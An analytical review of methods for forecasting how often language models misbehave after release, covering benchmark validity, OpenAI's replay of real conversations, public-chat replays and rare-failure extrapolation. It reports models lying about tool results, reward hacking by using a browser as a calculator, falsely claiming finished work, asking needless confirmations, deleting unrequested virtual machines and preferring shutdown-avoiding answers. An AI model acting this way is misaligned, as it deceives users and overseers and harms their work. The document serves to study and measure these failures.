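Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. When the correlation is strong, a developer who knows that the next model is more capable can predict the direction of the score without running the test, so running it adds little information. The direction depends on the behaviour being tested. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA but were more sycophantic.

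Later research suggests that the relationship between safety scores and general capability also depends on the metric and the models chosen. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores, compared with 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

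On the R-Judge safety test, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 of 0.690, where F1 is the test's main score. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A new release could therefore improve its score by labelling more records unsafe, without getting any better at recognising danger.

The researchers also got a misleading result from a small sample in another comparison. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A developer with seven releases could easily find a similar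 pattern by chance.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of models' general quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge was better (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, so differences between models and between languages had produced almost all of the original correlation. A correlation across many companies' models may likewise be a poor guide to how safety changes when one company makes its own model more capable.

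A release can also improve on one safety test and get worse on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label ranked models much less consistently than capability tests did. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that scores on eight safety benchmarks reflected three separate abilities. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), since both reward refusing harmful requests. But they usually did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. A single overall safety score may therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

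### From test scores to failures in use

None of these studies measured failures in use. Nakao and Takemoto graded plans in a simulator, and Ford and colleagues graded answers to prompts written as attacks. Li and colleagues state that their benchmark does not support estimates of incident rates in deployment. Wang and colleagues compared safety scores only with outside tests. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the strongest link was between AgentHarm and a set of jailbreak prompts (0.72), both of which measure compliance with harmful requests. These studies support the claim that scores differ between releases, but they do not test whether a change in score predicts a change in failures in use.

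A change in a benchmark score may not match the change in actual use, partly because the benchmark's mix of prompts differs from what users send. In Ford and colleagues' comparison, the attack success rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5, while the rate for prompts with images rose from 9% to 27%. The overall rate rose because half of the prompts had images. If 95% of harmful requests in use were text only, the overall rate would have fallen from about 29% to 26%. It would fall only if more than about 82% of those requests were text only, so a developer would need to know its traffic to predict even the direction of the change.

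Benchmarks are also too small to measure rare failures. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no misconduct in Li and colleagues' 80 runs, but they calculate that its true failure rate across such scenarios could be as high as 8.8%. A test of that size would be almost useless for distinguishing 30 failures per 100,000 responses from 40. A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it recognises that it is being tested.

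Comparing safety scores with the previous-rate baseline requires test scores and misbehaviour rates from the same releases. Outside researchers can run the tests but rarely have the usage data. Williams and colleagues had both kinds of data at OpenAI, and compared forecasts from adversarial test prompts with forecasts from replayed conversations.

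## Replaying real conversations with the next model

A developer with millions of users can test a candidate model on past conversations with its current model instead of inventing test prompts. The candidate writes the next reply in each conversation, and the developer counts how often those replies are harmful or dishonest. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They tried it on successive GPT-5 releases and compared its forecasts with what the models later did in ChatGPT.

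### From a past conversation to a forecast

The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, they give the candidate model the conversation up to and including that message. If a user planned a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked about train times, GPT-5.4 would receive the exchange up to that question, including GPT-5.2's replies, and answer the question.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add any important ones to the list they track, finalize the grading instructions for every kind, and have a grader label the replies. The resulting misbehaviour rates are the forecasts. After the release, the same grader labels real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

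The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show how the model and a user would influence each other over a longer exchange. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

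The researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of deception or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task. They refined these nine from a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Replaying conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise tests, and GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

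The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates. They made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Predicting rises and falls

OpenAI already had another possible signal, a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, which uses prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If a candidate gives a larger share of unsafe answers to these prompts than the current model does, the implied forecast is that misbehaviour will rise.

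Challenging Prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories, so there are 27 rises or falls to predict over three transitions. The first two rows below are the study's own totals, and the others come from its published list of all 27.

| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| 13 in which the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
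| 14 with smaller changes | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| 9 for GPT-5.4 alone | 7 (78%) | 7 (78%) |
| 24 without extremism | 17 (71%) | 16 (67%) |

Before release, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change by 1.5 times, not which ones will actually do so, as the study's most prominent result (12 out of 13) requires. Going by the published rates, which are rounded, the simulation predicted 12 changes that large and got the direction right in 10. It also got the direction right in 10 of the other 15 cases. The predicted direction therefore seems somewhat more reliable when the predicted change is large, although 12 cases are too few to be confident.

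Extremism accounts for much of the difference between the two methods. No model gave an extremist answer to any of the Challenging Prompts, so the score was always a tie, which the study counts as wrong. The simulation was right all three times, but on very little evidence. Its estimate rose from 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 1.3 for GPT-5.1, which would be a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

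The 13 large changes are also far from independent, because nine are in the four categories (including hate and extremism) that rose, fell and rose again together.

The Challenging Prompts scores change when OpenAI measures them again. In the study, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the hate prompts and 0.9% of those about sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 7.3% and 5.2% instead, and explains that it uses the latest versions of older models. With the newer scores, the prompts would have predicted a fall in both kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, when both rose, and would have been right in 5 of 9 cases instead of 7.

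### Violent wrongdoing and hate over three transitions

"Violent wrongdoing" means complying with requests about violent harm or related crimes, and "hate" means abusive, demeaning or violent content about protected groups. The simulation column below lists estimates for the old model and then the new one, so a distortion that affects both equally doesn't change the predicted direction.

| Transition | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Simulated rate per 100,000 replies | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts |
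|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent wrongdoing** | | | |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 19.7 → 24.9 | 14.8 → 6.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
| **Hate** | | | |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |

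For violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts predicted the wrong direction of change every time. A safety team that relied on them would have worried about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the two releases in which the real violation rate fell. One possible reason is that most violations in use come from milder requests than those in the test, and a model can get better at handling milder requests while getting worse at the hardest ones.

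The simulation predicted both these falls, and its forecast for GPT-5.4 was exactly right. For GPT-5.2, it predicted a large fall to 6.2, but the real rate rose to 24.9. The previous-rate baseline would have forecast 19.7, which is much closer.

Both methods correctly predicted the direction of change for hate each time. The simulation underestimated the size of all three changes, but its forecasts were still closer than the baseline, which used the previous rates. The simulation's forecasts were off by factors of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.6, compared with 3.3, 2.1 and 2.2 for the baseline.

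### The simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline

Across all 20 categories and three transitions, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is this high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are about 100 times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a baseline that uses the previous release's rates as its prediction. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 of the 20 categories, and the baseline in 13.

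The study's formal comparison used likelihood, on which the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To test whether the simulation was better overall, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination and calculated how often the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did. This happened in 66% of combinations (*p* = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that the simulation is more accurate.

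A few categories had a large influence on this result.

| Misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 | Previous rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

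The simulation's most successful forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and a developer who had seen the forecast would have known in advance. For made-up facts, the simulation predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose. The simulation was behind on average, but would have been ahead without made-up facts and much further behind without lying about tools.

Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors the baseline, and that the simulation has a bias that matters most in those categories. Measured by multiplicative error, the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But the baseline's error equals the size of the change, so choosing the categories that changed most selects those where the baseline did worst. Almost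 any forecast with some information would compare better with the baseline on that subset.

The researchers also compared the simulation's estimates with estimates based on Challenging Prompts. For each category, they fitted a line relating the three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, both on a logarithmic scale, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). However, a line fitted to three points is a weak baseline. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted a rate of 0.7, but the real rate was 11.4.

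Coverage of the study has sometimes left out the less favourable findings. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with the previous rate. A forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues attributes those figures to the GPT-5.4 study, although they combine all three transitions. For GPT-5.4 alone, four of the nine rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation was right on all four, and Challenging Prompts was right on two.

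### Three versions of the registered forecast

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The categories, the scoring rule and the observation period (7 to 21 days after launch) stayed the same.

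The researchers found two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. They had also miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting the error made those estimates more accurate.

| Version | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
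|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Behind (*p* = 0.64) | Ahead (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | Ahead (*p* = 0.20) | Ahead (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Behind (*p* = 0.66) | Ahead (*p* = 0.047) |

The simulation outperformed the previous rate on average only when the copying error was present. It outperformed Challenging Prompts more consistently, but the difference was not statistically significant in the only version made before release. The corrected difference is significant at the 5% level, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

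OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without qualification. They were registered before anyone on the team saw the outcomes, but the ones in the main analysis came after the launch, too late to influence it. The researchers disclosed this themselves, and without the registration it would have been hard for anyone else to find out.

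### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT across these releases. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. The test was retrospective and the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers describe the result as limited evidence.

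Finding the behaviour was easier than forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead it rose to 35.2, more than triple the earlier rate and about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why forecasts fail, the researchers separated two sources of error. The test environment may differ from the real one, for example because a tool responds differently, or the conversations may change between releases. After GPT-5.4 launched, they replayed its real conversations with the same model. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference between the replay and real use had to come from the environment or chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's results on replays of old and new conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

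These two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. Suppose the simulation gives 20 cases per 100,000 with the old conversations and 30 with the new ones, and the real rate is 15. The change in traffic makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and the environment makes it too high by a factor of 2, so the forecast of 20 is too high by a factor of only 1.33.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better.

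Before a release, a developer has no real conversations with the new model to check its forecast against, but it can replay the current model's conversations with the current model and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. For hate, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 14.3 and its real rate was 17.8. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast of 25.1 by the same proportion gives 31.2, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0. Across the nine categories with published figures, this correction would have reduced the geometric mean error from 1.48 to 1.39. The improvement is small and was calculated in hindsight, and the correction assumes that the simulated environment distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

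Traffic may matter more than the two-way split suggests. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI also updated its system instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would probably have given better forecasts. For the same reason, the previous-rate baseline might improve if it used only the last few weeks.

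### How rare a new misbehaviour the audit can find

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after the launch found none.

The threshold assumes that the audit always detects a new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new behaviours. To keep the overall risk of missing one below 5%, the chance of missing each must be below 0.5%. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

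The weak point is the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour with 10 examples, because calculator hacking is the only evidence for it. The threshold also applies to a check made after release. In a simulation of 200,000 replies, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about six times, fewer than the 10 that the researchers assume the audit needs. For behaviours that already have a grader, OpenAI's announcement gives a limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages, and anything much rarer needs a different method.

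### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests to other computers. The developer can't easily restore everything to its state at the time. It also can't let an untested model act on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict.

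Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex with GPT-5.4, replaying them with GPT-5.5. The simulator had the original task record, so it could repeat the real response whenever the new model made the same call. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

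To measure realism, the researchers showed a separate model a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. In the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, that model was itself the judge and chose the simulated version 42% of the time, according to OpenAI's system card.

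Realistic tool responses help, but they don't guarantee accurate misbehaviour rates. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

The best evidence that the method can predict changes in agents' behaviour comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's simulation predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, it would more often take actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI doesn't compare the forecast with the previous-rate baseline, but a forecast of no change would have missed the increase.

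Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the predicted rate as about 1 in 400 tasks. OpenAI describes such rates as low. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, because users increasingly leave agents to work unsupervised and may not notice what has happened. He also thinks OpenAI is wrong to identify misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, because that only catches a model whose reasoning looks guilty.

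Mowshowitz's complaint that changes in method prevent comparisons between system cards also applies to forecasting. The rate in the GPT-5.5 card was 0.01% for the same severity level, but OpenAI has since changed how it assigns severity, so we can't conclude that the rate rose 25-fold.

The same problem prevented a second full test of the ChatGPT forecasts. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, warning that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. By the time the GPT-5.6 card came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it judged it infeasible to compare the estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only release for which OpenAI has published both blinded forecasts across all the categories and a score for them.

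For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, the simulation predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work, 10% less concealed uncertainty, and no calculator hacking. Given the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, the calculator hacking prediction needs checking against real use, even though the software has improved. OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

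### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to the models to people who agreed to share their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

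The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The large differences between common and rare misbehaviour also raise this correlation. Ranking the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour is a better test, and it gave an average correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and real use. WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations are much older than the behaviour.

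WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. Its conversations are mostly short chats. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. Without it, the average error in the deception categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase in predictions of concealed uncertainty, where errors about tripled.

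WildChat's main advantage may be that it allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this, because both methods may simply be detecting ordinary faults such as made-up facts. GPT-5.4 may also judge other OpenAI models too leniently. Replacing it with an older model barely changed the ranking, but that model was also from OpenAI and could share the bias. WildChat results have been compared with real use only for OpenAI's models, and the dataset may suit those models unusually well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.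 Other developers would have to check the results against their own traffic.

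## Forecasting rare failures from near-failures

Deployment simulation estimates the rates of common misbehaviour by counting instances, but counting gives little information about failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs at rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *N* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, or about *e*⁻ʳᴺ, which is 5% when *rN* is about 3. A developer who sees no failures in *N* trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*N*.

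To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million responses, a developer would need about 30 million responses without one. A service that answers a billion messages a day would still produce a one-in-ten-million failure about 100 times a day. A test without failures also doesn't show how far below one in ten million the true rate is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the result looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

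A developer can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a query safely 99 times and harmfully the hundredth. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A query with a 1% elicitation probability for harmful answers is a near-failure, though it would probably look safe if the developer tried it only once. Developers may be able to use near-failures to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment will be.

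### Extending a line through the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, turned this idea into a forecasting method. The researchers sample queries from the same source as those expected in deployment and estimate each one's elicitation probability *p*. If the behaviour is producing one particular text, they can calculate *p* directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise they have to sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour.

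They then convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score runs from minus infinity at *p* = 0 to plus infinity at *p* = 1, so extending a trend in the scores can never give a probability above 100%.

Finally, Jones and colleagues rank the queries by score and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Out of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents roughly the riskiest 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the riskiest 1 in 100. They extend the line to forecast scores for rarer queries. This method is based on extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. They assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

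Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. The fitted line is

log(1/*n*) = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*,

where *a* is negative. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, solving for the score gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the forecast probability is *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))). Jones and colleagues print the solution with −*b* in place of +*b*, which doesn't follow from their previous line and is probably a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, who tested the method independently, use the version above.

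Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The line below goes through only these two points to keep the arithmetic short.

| One query in | −log *p* | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
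| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −log *p* by a third. Here *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −15.58. With the sign as printed, the formula gives 97% for the 1-in-100 query, but the test measured 0.1%.

If the same line held far enough, about one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time. A developer can also combine the forecasts with the measured probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

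### Results on Claude 3 models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models that are several generations old, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had another model write 100,000 requests for hazardous information. They divided these requests into small evaluation sets and much larger sets that simulated deployment. They compared the forecast from each evaluation set with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set.

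When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. Ordinary queries largely determine that curve, so it can easily fit the riskiest few poorly.

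The table converts the published errors, which are averages on a logarithmic scale, into the typical factor separating a forecast from the true value.

| What they forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

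If the typical error was a factor of 50 and 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even these errors could be small in absolute terms. But a developer relying on one forecast would not know whether it was among the bad ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific text, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In one test, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled 100 or more responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere in each response. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its responses. These results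 are encouraging because the test is closer to real failures, but it covered fewer cases.

The method also worked for non-adversarial instructions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using evaluation sets in which no prompt did. The typical error was a factor of 11, compared with about 13,000 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

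These deployments were all simulated. The largest had 500,000 queries, drawn from the same 100,000 for each substance, and the researchers compared forecasts with measured probabilities rather than with failures that users encountered. The baseline was a log-normal fit rather than the previous release's misbehaviour rate, so the results don't show that the method would help someone who already had data on an earlier model.

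### Relying on ten points

A line fitted to ten points can change a lot when one of them moves. In the example above, if the riskiest query's elicitation probability were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 29%, and if it were 0.5%, the forecast would fall to 4.4%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and a different random sample of queries would move all ten.

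Using more points makes the line steadier but brings in more ordinary queries, which may follow a different trend. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with two measures from WildChat conversations. For response length, the average error followed what they would expect from a straight tail, even with 500 points. But when they forecast how unpredictable the response's wording was, using 500 points instead of 10 made the average overestimate about six times as large.

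Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance alone tends to push forecasts upwards. The usual procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but on the logarithmic scale the highest score is rarer than that on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

Other errors depend on the model. The forecast will be too low if the true trend bends upwards beyond the tested range, and too high if it flattens. A more serious problem arises when the test misses a rare type of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no examples, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only queries without the trick, and fitting it more carefully would not help.

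Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This test is harder than the one by Jones and colleagues because real people wrote the prompts.

However, the direction of the error can vary. In a separate analysis of one of these models, where each deployment was ten times the size of the test, the average forecast for offensive words was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin.

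Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the straight line fits. They tried this on a model told never to reveal a password, where the test usually missed a rare and effective kind of attack. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for correcting the forecasts afterwards or training the model to leak less. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, but earlier attempts had left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Since training against an indicator can make it unreliable, they recommend checking the model with measurements that the training did not use.

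### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecast depends on accurate elicitation probabilities, but if a query fails once in 10,000 attempts, even a rough estimate takes tens of thousands of responses. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws responses from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a particular harmful response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of coming from the real model and a 1-in-10 chance of coming from the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 such responses, which add up to 0.1 failures per 1,000 samples, or the correct rate of 1 in 10,000.

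Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the altered model by adding to the original model's internal activity a pattern that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They also showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They sent five models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without jailbreaks. The middle column gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token. The last column gives the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

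| Model | One most-likely response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but after 10,000 samples Llama had given harmful answers to more of the requests than Qwen. An ordinary benchmark could miss a similar difference between two releases.

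These estimates depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. If a query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. A grader with that error rate might be adequate for measuring common misbehaviour. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but for an agent each sample could be a long and expensive task.

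Wu and Hilton studied a related problem, in which the randomness comes from the input. They estimated how often random inputs would make a small language model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity without finding an input that triggers the token, and both beat ordinary sampling.

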